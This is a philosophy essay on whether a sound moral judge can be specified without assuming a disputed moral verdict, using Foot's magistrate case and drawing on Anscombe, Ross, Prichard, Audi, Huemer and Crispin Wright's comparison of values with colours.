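# Whether Sound Moral Judgement Can Be Specified Without Assuming a Moral View

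## What it means to specify a sound moral judge

People often defend a moral claim by saying that anyone whose moral sense works properly can see that it is true. This resembles an appeal to good eyesight. But it is hard to describe a properly working moral sense without assuming the disputed claim, a problem that mostly does not arise with eyesight. The problem belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true, and to moral epistemology, the study of how anyone could know them.

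Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) describes a magistrate facing rioters who demand a culprit for a crime. Nobody knows who committed it, and the mob holds five hostages whom the magistrate can save only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot compared him with the driver of a runaway tram, who can steer from a track where five men are working onto a track where there is one. She expected readers to say without hesitation that the driver should steer toward the one man, but wrote that "most of us would be appalled" at the framing. The corruption of a court does not fully explain this reaction, because Foot found that the horror remained when she replaced the magistrate with a private individual who kills someone and passes him off as the criminal.

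Suppose Ruth finds it obvious that the magistrate must not have the man executed, while Saul finds it obvious that he should, because five deaths are worse than one. They agree that the man is innocent, that the mob means its threat and that the trick will work. Ruth concludes that something is wrong with Saul's moral sense, much as Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that a person who treats such an execution as open to consideration "shows a corrupt mind". Saul thinks that Ruth is squeamish, and that she overlooks the five deaths because the one is more vivid to her.

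Other people share Saul's view. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone concerned, and their critics have long cited punishments of this kind against them. Sprigge (1965), in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, remained a utilitarian despite such examples. He thought them fanciful, and he added that a theory that never conflicted with what comes naturally to ordinary people could not criticise anyone's morality. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, reports unpublished data from Peng and colleagues, who put a version of the story to Chinese undergraduates and to American undergraduates of European descent. The Americans tended to answer that the authorities had done wrong, and the Chinese students that they had done right. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups on factual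 questions, such as whether the framed man would suffer. One unpublished survey of students is weak evidence about two nations, but it suggests that real people hold both views.

Foot argued that the tram case differs because the driver must injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The magistrate would be injuring one man to help others, and our duty not to injure is generally stricter than our duty to help. This will not persuade Saul, but Foot claimed only that it shows a person can hold both verdicts without inconsistency. Where helping some people means injuring others, she wrote, "the whole matter is open to dispute".

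### Intuitions, faculties and eye tests

Ruth and Saul each have a moral intuition, meaning that a moral claim seems true to them and they have not inferred it from other claims. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* sets out the view that such seemings resemble those of perception and memory. A straight stick in water seems bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, an intuition can be mistaken, and a person can have one without believing the claim. An intuition is also different from a hunch or a guess. Psychologists often reserve the word for fast, automatic reactions, but here an intuition need not be fast, and a claim may come to seem true only after years of thought.

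Bedke points out that obviousness is relative to people, so a claim that is obvious to Ruth may not be obvious to Saul. Philosophers who want a standard that does not vary in this way appeal to self-evidence. On the usual account, a truth is self-evident if understanding it adequately is enough to give a person justification for believing it. Such a truth need not be obvious to everyone. Most people, for example, need a moment to see that one man can be both father and grandfather of the same child. So whether Ruth or Saul finds her verdict obvious does not show whether it is self-evident.

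By a moral faculty I mean^

 whatever capacities produce a person's moral judgements, with no suggestion of a separate organ or sense. The eighteenth-century intuitionist Richard Price credited moral knowledge to the understanding, against the sentimentalists, who credited it to feeling, and the term leaves room for both. It also leaves room for people who reject the old picture of a special power of intuition. Bernard Williams thought that critics had "demolished" that picture, and Lenman, in *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*, who quotes him, does not accept it either. Ruth and Saul still reach their verdicts somehow, and each still thinks that the other's way of reaching them has gone wrong. To make that charge good, they need a specification: a statement of the conditions under which someone's moral judgement counts as sound.

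Suppose instead that they had quarrelled about a coat, which Ruth calls green and Saul calls brown. An optician can show Saul plates of coloured dots in which people with ordinary colour vision read a numeral and people with red-green colour blindness usually cannot. She knows which numeral each plate contains because the printer put it there, so she could mark the test even if she were colour-blind herself, and she needs no opinion about the coat. If Saul fails, he has as much reason as Ruth to distrust his judgement of the coat's colour, since telling green from brown draws on the same ability that the plates test.

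A moral equivalent of the eye test would have to reveal a fault in someone without using the disputed verdict as evidence, and connect that fault with the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* requires the same of anyone who attributes a moral disagreement to irrationality. Its example is that white Southerners in the United States are more sympathetic than Northerners to violence in response to an insult. The entry finds no good evidence that either side is partial, misinformed or cognitively impaired, and doubts that one side could call the other abnormal without using a premise that only someone who already accepts the conclusion has reason to grant.

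Some philosophers think the magistrate case does reveal a fault of the right kind. *Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that responses to the case show cognitive defects, including partiality, that ideal judges would not have. That could be true, but Fitzpatrick reports the contrary view of John Doris and Alexandra Plakias, who argued that the students had nothing at stake because they were judging an invented town. To settle the matter as an optician would, someone would have to find evidence of the students' partiality other than their answers about the framing. Crispin Wright argued that morals differ from colour in principle on this point, because whether someone is fit to judge a moral question is itself a moral question.

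### How much morality a specification assumes

A specification is neutral if someone can state and apply it without assuming any moral claim. In the magistrate's case, it might define a sound judge as someone who knows how many people will die on each course, does not contradict herself, and is not drunk, exhausted or related to anyone in the town. Ruth and Saul can both check whether they meet these conditions, and both do, yet they still disagree. Tightening the conditions helps only up to a point because, as Fitzpatrick notes, conditions close to omniscience make sound judgement impossible for humans, while weak ones clearly allow disagreement.

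A shared-premise specification assumes some moral claims, but only ones that both sides of the dispute accept. For example, it might say that a sound judge counts the innocent man's death as at least as grave a loss as the death of any one hostage. Such premises are easy to find. The Chinese students in the survey tended to hold the townspeople responsible for the man's punishment, which Fitzpatrick takes as a sign of concern for his liberty. On Fitzpatrick's reading, both groups valued individual liberty and communal harmony but differed over how to trade one against the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* describes a similar but wider pattern, in which people nearly everywhere espouse a few core values, such as benevolence, fairness and loyalty, but interpret and rank them differently. Agreement therefore tends to end when people weigh these values against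 each other, which is also where Ruth and Saul disagree.

A partisan specification assumes a moral claim that one side rejects. Ruth might propose that a sound judge sees that no number of lives saved could justify executing an innocent man. Saul could equally propose that a sound judge considers only the number of deaths.

The grade of a specification depends on who is arguing. A ringleader of the mob who thinks that the framed man's people count for less would reject the premise that the man's death matters as much as a hostage's. A specification that includes this premise is therefore partisan against the ringleader, even if Ruth and Saul both accept it. Neutral-sounding wording can also hide the grade. People can agree that a judge should "give justice its proper weight" while disagreeing about what that weight is. "Impartial" is ambiguous in the same way. If it means being willing to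 judge like cases alike, whoever is involved, Ruth and Saul both pass. If it means adding up lives and acting on the total, Ruth fails, and Saul has built his conclusion into a word that she was ready to accept. Some feminist and Marxist critics reject the standard of impartiality itself as biased against women or workers, though the encyclopedia's entry on moral epistemology notes that this complaint seems to rely on the ideal it attacks.

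### What a specification is for

Whether any of this is a defect depends on what the specification is for. A philosopher may offer it as an account of moral truth, on which an act's wrongness consists in its being condemned by judges of a certain kind. A hospital choosing an ethics committee wants a way to pick out reliable judges, regardless of what makes their judgements true. Ruth may just want to use the specification to persuade Saul.

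A circular definition can fail for one of these uses and still work for another. Garcia (2024), in *Circular Definitions of ‘Good’ and the Good of Circular Definitions*, discusses two deliberately silly definitions from the philosopher Burgess. The first says that a thing is a cow if and only if King Charles knows that it is a cow, and the second replaces "knows" with "believes". Both use the word "cow" to define a cow, so neither reduces the idea to simpler ones. But they differ in use, because you can find out whether the King believes Bessie is a cow by asking him, without looking at her, whereas to establish that he knows it, you must first establish that she is a cow, since nobody can know something false.

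A similar definition for wrongness instead of cows would be "An act is wrong if and only if calm and informed people would judge it wrong." It uses "wrong" on both sides, so it could not explain wrongness to someone who lacked the idea. One could still apply it by gathering calm and informed people and asking them. That procedure fails if "judge it wrong" is changed to "see that it is wrong", because people can see that an act is wrong only if it is. To know whether Ruth sees that the magistrate's choice is wrong or merely judges it so, one would first have to settle whether it is wrong.

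Even as an account of what moral truth is, a circular definition may be worth something. Garcia defends one for the concept of value and compares such definitions to rules of grammar, which can enlighten people who already speak the language perfectly. Krister Bykvist also accepts a circular definition of value, but doubts that it counts as an analysis, because one has to know which things are good to apply it. Both can be right, since an account can show how our moral ideas are connected without helping someone who needs to know whether to trust Saul.

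Persuasiveness and reliability are also distinct. Suppose Ruth chooses her advisers from people who condemn the framing, then consults them on a question she finds harder, such as whether the magistrate may jail the ringleaders without charge. If she is right about the framing, she may have chosen well, but Saul has no reason to listen to them. Mckeon (2015), in *Inference, Circularity, and Begging the Question*, holds that the fault in begging the question lies in how someone uses an argument, not in its inference. "Sound judges condemn the framing, and what sound judges condemn is wrong, so the framing is wrong" is valid, and its premises may well be true. But it is useless against someone who doubts the conclusion and has no other way of telling who the sound judges are. Nor does persuading someone show that an argument is reliable, since two people can share a false premise.

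### Why the question arises on most views of morality

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts which do not depend on anyone's attitudes and which careful inquiry can discover. They need a specification to tell who is discovering them. Many realists answer the argument from disagreement by predicting that most moral disputes would end among people who were fully rational, reflective, impartial and informed. The prediction is worth making only if the description of those people does not include having the right moral answers, since they would then agree by definition. Not every realist makes this prediction. Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, defends irreducibly moral truths and argues that disagreement does not undermine them. But a realist who claims to know what the magistrate should do still needs to explain why Ruth, say, has found the truth and Saul has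 not.

Constructivists hold that moral facts are relative to an evaluative stance, so specifying the stance helps to settle what the facts are. Richard Brandt's theory shows why the choice of stance matters. As Doris and Stich explain in *As a Matter of Fact*, Brandt tested moral judgements against the attitudes that people would have if they were impartial, fully and vividly informed, and free from abnormal states such as insanity, fatigue or depression. If everyone's attitudes would then agree, the judgements that fit them are justified for all. If two people, Ruth and Saul, both meet the conditions and still differ, each one's judgement is justified for that person. Brandt, who had studied Hopi attitudes to the suffering of animals, accepted that his theory did lead to relativism. A constructivist could avoid this by adding a condition that excludes Saul, but would then have to defend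 the condition without appealing to the moral facts that it helps to create.

Expressivists take moral claims to express attitudes rather than to describe moral facts. They need not treat all attitudes as equally good. They can try to explain how an attitude is justified, and some of them use a thin notion of truth, on which calling a moral claim true is only endorsing it. So they too want to tell a sound sensibility from a faulty one. On their view, however, calling Saul's sensibility faulty seems to express one more attitude, and Saul can call his critic's sensibility faulty in the same way. Error theorists hold that moral statements are systematically false because there are no moral facts. This gives them a simpler answer, that Ruth and Saul are both mistaken and neither has a moral sense that could be working properly.

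## The appeal to what a sound moral sense would find obvious

When Ruth claims that anyone with a working moral sense can see that the magistrate must not have the innocent man executed, she is giving an argument, even if she never spells it out. If p stands for the claim that he must not, the argument runs:

1. It seems obvious to Ruth that p.
2. p would seem obvious to anyone whose moral faculty works properly.
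3. What seems obvious to such a person is probably true.
4. So p is probably true, and those who deny it are defective in some way.

The claim that p is probably true follows from premises 2 and 3 together. The other half of the conclusion, the charge against Saul, needs only premise 2 and the fact that p does not seem obvious to him, so it would still follow if p were false. The deduction does not depend on Ruth's own reaction, which she offers as evidence about how other people with sound faculties would react.

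The conclusion is also slightly too strong. Premise 2 is about how things seem, but denying p means disbelieving it, and people can disbelieve what seems obvious to them, as they do when a straight stick looks bent in water. A utilitarian like Sprigge could be fully horrified by the framing and still judge that the magistrate should go ahead. The argument shows no defect in him, and at most shows one in people like Saul, to whom the framing does not seem wrong.

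### What supports the premises

Ruth is a good authority on how things seem to her, but not a perfect one. She may have inferred her verdict from a rule she learned as a child, in which case it is not an intuition. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, describes a way to check. Utilitarians told him that a promise binds us only because of the good that comes from keeping it. He made what he called "a very genuine attempt" to stop thinking that promises bind us in their own right, and found that he could not. Ruth could try the same with her verdict on the framing. If she fails, she has reason to think her reaction is stable, though Saul's may be just as stable.

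Premise 3 depends on what "works properly" means. If it means that the faculty gives right answers, the premise is true by definition, but nobody could establish premise 2 without first settling whether p is right. If it means that the person is alert, informed and normally developed, we could find out, at least in principle, whether everyone of that kind finds p obvious. But we would need a further reason to trust them, since healthy faculties can mislead, as when healthy eyes see a straight stick in water as bent. The argument seems strongest to someone who uses the second meaning in premise 2 and the first in premise 3.

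Ruth cannot support premise 2 simply by generalising from her own case, because that assumes that her faculty works properly, and Saul could assume the same about his. She could count how many people agree with her, but the survey of Chinese and American students offers her little support. Philosophers who have relied on this premise have usually instead described what a mind needs before it can see moral truths, and explained disagreement by saying that dissenters lack it.

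### Upbringing, exercise and maturity

Aristotle thought that people who don't find a moral truth obvious may lack a good upbringing. Early in the *Nicomachean Ethics* he writes that students need good habits before lectures on ethics can help them. Those who have been well brought up already have the starting points, or can easily get them, and don't need to know the reason for them. He is blunter in the *Topics*, where he writes that people who wonder whether they should honour the gods and love their parents need punishment, while people who wonder whether snow is white need to look.

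As advice about who should attend the lectures, this may be sensible. To support premise 2, however, Ruth would need to say which upbringings are good without mentioning the verdicts that they produce. Saul had an upbringing too, and his parents may have taken great care to teach him that a stranger's life matters as much as a friend's. (Aristotle's person of practical wisdom, whose judgement sets the standard for others, raises the same difficulty.)

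Thomas Reid's *Morals* (1788) puts more weight on practice in using one's conscience. Reid, a Scottish philosopher of common sense, held that the first principles of morals are self-evident to anyone who has a conscience and has taken the trouble to exercise it, and that disuse or bad habits can spoil a person's moral judgement. He thought it futile to argue directly for a first principle, because any proof would assume either the principle itself or something no more evident. He therefore held that people must appeal to common sense in disputes about such principles.

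Ruth and Saul could both quote Reid. He held it self-evident that justice should prevail when it forbids something that generosity or gratitude recommends, and this principle favours Ruth. He also held it self-evident that we should treat people as we would think it right for them to treat us if we changed places. Saul will point out that the magistrate can imagine himself in the place of the five hostages, and Ruth will point out that he can do the same with the man on the scaffold.

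Reid does suggest one check that people can carry out without knowing the right answer. He believed that people misjudge what they owe to others mainly because of self-love, and that this bias disappears when they imagine trading places. If Saul approved of the framing when he imagined being a hostage but condemned it when he imagined being the scapegoat, he would reveal such a bias. But Ruth and Saul are both strangers to the town, and each gives the same verdict whichever person they imagine being, so the check reveals no bias in either of them.

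In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard argued that we grasp an obligation as immediately as we grasp a mathematical truth, such as that a three-sided figure must have three angles. We may need to learn some facts first. For example, someone may not see that telling a story would be wrong until he realises that it would hurt a listener. Once we know the facts, Prichard thought, no further argument is needed or possible.

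Prichard anticipated the objection that obligations cannot be self-evident if some people don't recognise them. He replied that only a developed moral being can appreciate an obligation, that people develop to different degrees, and that a failure usually comes from not thinking enough about the facts. We can check whether Saul has thought about the facts, and he has. The remaining explanation is that he is less developed than Ruth, but Prichard gives no way to tell how developed someone is apart from their ability to appreciate obligations. Prichard also conceded that even the best people are blind to many of their obligations, so Ruth cannot infer from her general goodness that she is not the one who is blind here.

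Ross made a similar comparison but claimed less. A child learns from pairs of matches and pairs of balls that two and two make four, and later sees that it could not be otherwise. Ross thought we likewise notice that keeping this or that promise is right and then, with enough maturity and attention, see that any promise gives us some reason to keep it. Only the fact that a feature of an act counts for or against it becomes self-evident, and Ross called this a prima facie duty. He thought a verdict on a particular act is never self-evident but is a "considered opinion (it is never more)", because every act has many such features and no principle fixes how to add them up.

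Ross would therefore have rejected premise 2 as Ruth uses it. He could have agreed that the man's innocence obviously counts against executing him, but Saul can agree with that too. Ross did think our duty not to harm people is generally stricter than our duty to help them, and that we should not in general kill one person to keep another alive. But "in general" leaves open what to do when there are five hostages.

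Maturity does not seem to settle what a person finds self-evident, either. Ross took G. E. Moore to hold that we can see immediately that the right act is whichever one produces the most good. He asked his readers to imagine that keeping a promise would give one person 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would give someone else 1,001. On the view he attributed to Moore, we should break the promise, but Ross thought that we should keep it. It would be hard to argue that either man was immature or had thought too little about the question.

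### Anscombe's refusal to argue

Elizabeth Anscombe thought Ross's position almost as bad as Moore's, because Ross allowed that something like the national interest could outweigh the evil of having an innocent person condemned. She held in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) that judicially punishing a man for what he is known not to have done is "intrinsically unjust", whatever the consequences. Anyone who disputed this, she wrote, "would only be pretending not to know what 'unjust' means".

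This is plausible as a claim about the word "unjust", but Saul can accept it. He can say that the execution would be a clear case of injustice and that the magistrate should still go through with it, because five people will die otherwise. Anscombe saw this possibility and agreed that people can reasonably ask whether they might ever need to commit an injustice. Showing that they never do would require an account of human nature and of what it is for a human life to flourish. She admitted that philosophers had no such account and were in no position to supply one, and she declined to argue the point.

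People often overlook that she limited the charge of corruption to someone who thinks "in advance" that the execution might be an option. In a footnote, she calls a person who is drawn to it in the actual emergency "merely a normally tempted human being". Oddly, this means that a magistrate about to carry out the execution may be less corrupt than Saul, who is considering it in a classroom. The distinction makes more sense given her suspicion that rehearsing such choices makes people readier to consent to similar acts. She also complained that invented cases allow only two courses, when a real official might pretend to comply and secretly arrange the prisoner's escape. But Saul can reply that he wants to know what to do if no escape is possible.

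*Two Cases of Moral Corruption*, an essay in *Forma de Vida*, raises the concern that refusing to engage with such people leads to dogmatism. It takes Anscombe to have excluded the person from consideration. But her sentence is about excluding the action, and she says only that she does not want to argue with the person. The essay is more helpful on what the corruption might be. It describes a corrupt mind as one that has lost its grasp of a concept, rather than one that is mistaken about a fact. The dons who defended Truman's decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki knew that the bombs killed innocent people, and did not deny that killing the innocent is murder, but they talked in a way that avoided applying the word to the bombings. Such people need to be reminded of what they already know more than they need to be refuted.

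This may be true of people who avoid the word "murder", but Saul will say, if asked, that the magistrate would be murdering a man to save five others. Ruth can insist that he has still lost the concept, because anyone who grasped what murder is would treat it as out of the question, but that is what they disagree about. Elsewhere in the same paper, Anscombe praised the thought that "perhaps I am hopelessly wrong in some essential way". It is hard to see how someone could act on that thought while refusing to hear from people who disagree with them.

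### Understanding a claim and accepting it

Recent intuitionists have revived interest in Ross, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), but they say less about immature or corrupt minds. The usual account of self-evidence rests on adequate understanding. Its best-known defender is Robert Audi, in *The Good in the Right* (2004). He adds that a person who believes a self-evident truth on the basis of that understanding knows it. To understand a claim adequately, a person must know what its words mean, be able to apply it to a suitable range of cases, see some of what it implies and distinguish it from similar claims.

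Audi allows that someone can adequately understand a self-evident truth and still not believe it, so his account does not by itself show that dissenters misunderstand it. Even if p were self-evident, Saul might understand it as well as Ruth does and merely fail to believe something he has justification for believing.

An examiner could, up to a point, check whether Saul understands p adequately without considering whether he agrees with it. The examiner could ask him whether p forbids the magistrate to punish a man he wrongly believes guilty, or to jail an innocent man for a night, and whether p implies that the magistrate must let fifty hostages die. A utilitarian who has spent years attacking p would probably answer these questions better than Ruth, just as an atheist can be an expert on the doctrine of the Trinity.

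If the examination ends there, Saul passes, though p still does not seem true to him. Ruth may then feel that he understands p only in a thin sense and has not grasped the significance of the man's innocence. But if her only way to tell who has grasped it is whether they reject framing the man, she is testing for agreement rather than understanding. If someone doubts that one man can be both father and grandfather of the same child, you can remove the doubt by describing a man who has a child with his own daughter. A fuller description can't help Saul in the same way, because he already has the whole of the magistrate's case in front of him.

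Michael Huemer's *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005) defends a principle that avoids questions about who understands what. Roughly, if something seems true to you, you have some justification for believing it, as long as there is no defeater. A defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false, or that its seeming true is a poor guide in this instance. On this view Ruth needs neither premise 2 nor premise 3. If p seems true to her and she has no defeater, she has some justification for believing p, and she needn't claim anything about how other people's faculties work.

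This is an improvement, but the principle also justifies Saul, at least initially, in believing that the magistrate should frame the man, so it gives Ruth no grounds for calling him defective. Huemer thinks that some kinds of intuition are more reliable than others, but that claim needs its own defence.

Some philosophers also doubt that a claim's seeming true always justifies believing it. Susanna Siegel describes Jill, who believes for no good reason that Jack is angry with her, and whose belief makes his neutral face look angry to her. It would be strange if the way his face looks now gave her good reason for the belief that made it look that way. Years of reading utilitarians might similarly have made the framing seem right to Saul, and years of religious instruction might have made it seem unthinkable to Ruth. Neither can rule this out just by noticing how strongly the verdict strikes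 them.

### Four ways the verdict enters

If Ruth keeps the original argument and tries to strengthen premise 2 by describing the sound judge more fully, she may put her verdict into the description without meaning to. Saul may do the same with his.

The simplest way to guarantee that sound judges agree with a moral view is to include that view in the definition of a sound judge. Ruth defines sound judges as people who treat innocence as an absolute bar to punishment, and Saul defines them as people who count only deaths. But neither has given the other any reason to think that what such judges find obvious is true, which is what they now dispute.

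We could also leave soundness undefined and choose the judges by how they answer. Ross built ethics on the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people", and a few lines later on those of "the best people". We can tell who is well educated from their schooling, but we need some moral opinions to tell who is best. Ruth might nominate judges who resigned rather than enforce unjust laws, and Saul might nominate doctors who have had to choose which casualties to treat first. The bias can be innocent, since Ruth may admire her nominees partly because they are the sort who would refuse to frame anyone. She could guard against it by agreeing a list with Saul before anyone on it has heard of the magistrate, and keeping everyone on it afterwards. Ross's own safeguard was to reject a conviction only when it conflicts with others that survive reflection better, but this does not help with two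 sets of convictions that are each consistent and survive reflection equally well.

Sometimes the appeal depends on a single word. "No decent person would hang an innocent man to quiet a mob" sounds like an observation about decent people. If "decent" means kind, honest and reliable, the claim may be false, since Saul could be all of these and still favour the hanging. If "decent" also means unwilling to hang innocent men, the claim is trivially true. Saul might say that any unbiased person would save the five, but "unbiased" is ambiguous in the same way as "impartial". Ruth has no friends or enemies in the town, so she is biased only if it is a bias to care more about whether the magistrate kills than about how many people die.

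The last way is to wait until someone disagrees and then look for a fault in them. When Ruth and Saul learn each other's verdicts, she decides that philosophy seminars have numbed him, and he decides that she is squeamish. Ross did something similar when he imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom had made the other a promise. He wrote that anyone who thought the promise no longer binding, because breaking it could not damage public trust, "may be suspected of not having reflected on what a promise is".

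Such explanations are sometimes correct, and it is fine to look for one only after hearing a strange answer. Doctors often begin from strange behaviour, but they then look for other evidence of the illness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral epistemology lists some causes of moral disagreement that we could investigate in this way, including different beliefs about religion or economics, a personal stake, the grip of an ideology, and abnormal fear or depression. Before a man facing a death sentence gives his opinion of capital punishment, we know that he has a stake in the question. If Ruth suspects that Saul is numb, she should find out whether he is also unmoved by suffering in cases where they agree about what to do. She should also ask whether she would have thought him numb if he had calmly condemned the framing.

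### When a claim is more certain than any test

Something like this argument seems right for some moral claims, although so far it has looked bad for anyone who uses it. Suppose a man sincerely sees nothing wrong with torturing a child for fun. We would conclude, without first needing a theory of moral competence, that something had gone badly wrong with his moral faculty. If a theory implied that he was a perfectly competent judge, we would reject the theory.

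Ross defended this order, holding that some of our moral convictions are knowledge and that we should test theories against them instead of the other way round. Prichard argued more generally that some knowledge must come before any test for it. If we could not know something until a test showed that we knew it, we would first have to know the result of that test, which would require another test, and so on without end. According to the encyclopedia's entry, defenders of moral knowledge also claim that we should assume by default that we know some moral truths, because we argue about morals and appeal to evidence as though there were something to be right about. The entry calls these points less than decisive, but they put some burden on the sceptic.

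Denying a moral claim can then be real evidence of defect, but the strength of that evidence depends on how sure the person assessing the denial already was of the claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth is 90% confident that Saul is a sound judge before she hears his view of a moral claim, p. She thinks that sound judges get questions like this right 95% of the time and unsound ones 50% of the time. If she is 99% sure of p, his denial should lower her confidence that he is sound to about 52%. If she is undecided about p, her confidence should stay at 90%. Saul, if he were 99% sure that p is false, could do the same calculation about Ruth and also arrive at about 52%.

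Ruth's estimate of how often sound judges go wrong also matters. She can reasonably think that they almost never go wrong about torturing children for fun, but she has less reason to think so about the magistrate's case. Ross would not have called p self-evident, Foot wrote that such questions are open to dispute, Sprigge kept his utilitarianism, and many students with no apparent defect approved of the framing. Suppose Ruth comes to think that sound judges mistakenly reject p 30% of the time. Even if she remains 99% sure of p, Saul's denial should then lower her confidence in his soundness only from 90% to about 85%. She could insist that all these other people are unsound too, but she would need evidence besides their opinion of the magistrate.

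The defence allows Ruth to believe p without first specifying a sound judge in neutral terms. If she has good reason to be very sure of p, it also allows her to treat Saul's denial as a sign that something may be wrong with him. But it doesn't make p any more certain. She inferred that Saul is defective from the truth of p, so she cannot then support p by pointing out that only defective people deny it. The defence also gives Saul no reason to change his mind, and for that she would need something more like the optician's plates.

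## Crispin Wright's argument that fitness to judge is itself a moral question

Crispin Wright argued that nobody can test a moral judge the way the optician tests Saul's eyes, because some of the conditions the judge must meet are themselves moral. He made the argument in *Moral Values, Projection and Secondary Qualities* (1988), an address to the joint session of the Mind Association and the Aristotelian Society. He was attacking a comparison between values and colours that John McDowell had defended in *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985).

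The comparison with colour is attractive because colours seem to depend on us, yet we can be wrong about them. Many philosophers think that a ripe tomato is red only because of how it looks to people, whereas a square tile would be square even if nobody could see or touch it. They call colour a secondary quality and shape a primary one. But colour-blind people make mistakes about tomatoes. If wrongness were like redness, it could depend on human responses but not on everyone's, and Ruth could treat Saul as morally colour-blind.

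### Tracking a property or fixing it

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them, while Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious. Wright called this the Euthyphro contrast and applied it to human judges too. Suppose every fit judge condemns the magistrate for framing the man. The judges may be recognising that the act is wrong, as it would have been whatever they thought, or their condemning it may be what makes it wrong.

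To choose between these, we need a statement of how the judgement and the property go together. It is tempting to say that a thing is red if and only if people would judge it red in good conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains why this fails, using the example of a red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room. To judge its colour, people must turn on the light, and in the light it turns green. They would therefore judge it green in good conditions, although it is red now. Wright avoided the problem by moving the conditions to the front:

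If conditions C obtain, then (x is F if and only if the subject judges that x is F).

He called this a provisional equation. It covers the chameleon only in good light, where its colour and people's judgement of its colour agree, and not in the dark. The conditions for judging red are ordinary. The surface is in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in light like that found outdoors, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer knows which object she is judging, attends to it, has normal eyesight and a clear head, understands the word "red", and has no doubt that all these conditions are met.

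Socrates could accept the equation as readily as Euthyphro, so Wright proposed four tests to show when judgement fixes a property. One is that the equation must be knowable a priori, meaning that people who understand the concept can see it is true just by thinking about it. Wright held that anyone who understands "red" knows that red things look red to ordinary people in ordinary daylight, and that other things do not. They don't need an experiment to know this, though they do need to look at a tomato to find out whether it is red.

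The conditions must also be substantial. If C included "whatever else the observer needs in order to be right", the equation would be true of any property, so it would show nothing special about colour. Wright instead specifies conditions such as daylight and attention.

Wright's independence condition is that we must be able to state C without assuming which things are F. If the observer's judgement settles what colour the tomato is, we can't assume that its colour is already settled when we state the conditions for making that judgement. She has to understand "red", but she can do so without knowing the colour of any particular thing.

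Finally, there must be no better explanation of why the equation passes the other tests than that our judgements determine the facts. An equation for pain would pass those tests, since people who understand what pain is judge that they are in pain exactly when they are. But this is because people cannot miss their own pains, not because judging creates the pain. Wright found no such rival explanation for red, and concluded that our best judgements of colour determine what colours things have.

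Normal eyesight is the condition most likely to conceal a circularity. In *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, the text of a 1987 lecture, Wright distinguishes two possible meanings of "normal". Normal eyes could be eyes that work as most people's do most of the time, or eyes whose capacity to detect red is free from interference. On the second meaning, the equation assumes that redness is there for people to detect, so only the first, statistical meaning suits the claim that judgement determines colour. The phrase "works properly" in Ruth's argument was similarly ambiguous.

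Judgements of shape fail the tests. An observer has to look at a tile from several angles to be sure it is square, so C would have to require that its shape stay the same while she moves around it, which assumes that it already has a shape. Several observers looking from different sides at the same moment could avoid this assumption. But people also find out whether a tile is square by measuring its sides and angles, and nobody can know by reflection alone that careful looking and correct measuring will agree. Wright calls their agreement a "deep fact of experience". The observers are therefore tracking the tile's shape.

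### Jones's remark

Wright's example of a moral judgement is that Jones's remark was culpably insensitive. Suppose Jones joked at a dinner about people who can't keep a job, and one of the guests had just lost hers. Whether he is to blame depends on what he was trying to do and whether he should have known about the guest. Wright therefore requires the judge to have examined Jones's motives, the consequences of the remark, and those he could have foreseen. She must also have made no mistake of logic or non-moral fact, taken account of everything morally relevant, and given the matter her full attention. Finally, she must have no doubt that she meets these conditions.

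A person could do almost all of this and still think the guest should learn to take a joke. Wright therefore adds that the judge must be "a morally-suitable subject", who accepts the right moral principles or "has the right moral intuitions or sentiments, or whatever".

This condition fails two of the tests. It is not substantial, because the words "or whatever" let it include any moral equipment the judge needs to reach the right verdict, and it is then hard to describe how she could go wrong. It also fails the independence test. To say which principles or sentiments are right, we must already know something about which remarks are culpably insensitive, so the judges who meet the condition cannot be what settles such facts. The requirement to consider everything morally relevant seems to have the same fault, though less obviously, since whether it matters that Jones was nervous, or that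 everyone else laughed, is partly a moral question.

Wright concluded that a moral judgement has a proper pedigree only if it meets "conditions the satisfaction of some of which is, irreducibly, a moral question". He thought the comparison with colour could only encourage "a misconceived confidence in the objectivity of morals".

Wright did not conclude that wrongness must be like shape instead. In *Truth in Ethics* (1995), he gives the example of ice on a pond. The ice explains why people believe that the pond has frozen, but it also explains why the goldfish gather at the bottom, why someone slips, and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero. He thinks the wrongness of an act can explain effects of this sort only through somebody's recognising that the act is wrong. If he is right, morality has nothing like the thermometer, or like the ruler people use to check their judgements of shape.

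### Attempts to do without the moral condition

Without the moral condition, the equation leads to a contradiction in the magistrate case. The equation covers every judge who meets the conditions, so if Ruth and Saul both meet them, the framing is wrong if and only if Ruth judges it wrong, and if and only if Saul judges it wrong. Since Ruth judges it wrong and Saul does not, it would be both wrong and not wrong. Anyone who accepts the equation must therefore hold that one of them fails a condition. Both have the same facts, make no errors of logic and pay full attention, so the failure must be moral.

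With colour, Wright could appeal to what is statistically normal. That would not settle the magistrate's case if normal people are divided about it, as the Chinese and American students were. Even where almost everyone agrees, we don't seem able to know by reflection alone that most people's moral responses are right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Simon Blackburn's remark that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, "it just means that everybody has deteriorated". Later deterioration would not count if the standard were how people actually are now. Wright likewise says that tomatoes would not stop being red if we all went colour-blind. But in morals we would also need to know that people had not already deteriorated, and a slave-owner in 1750 could have appealed to how people actually were then.

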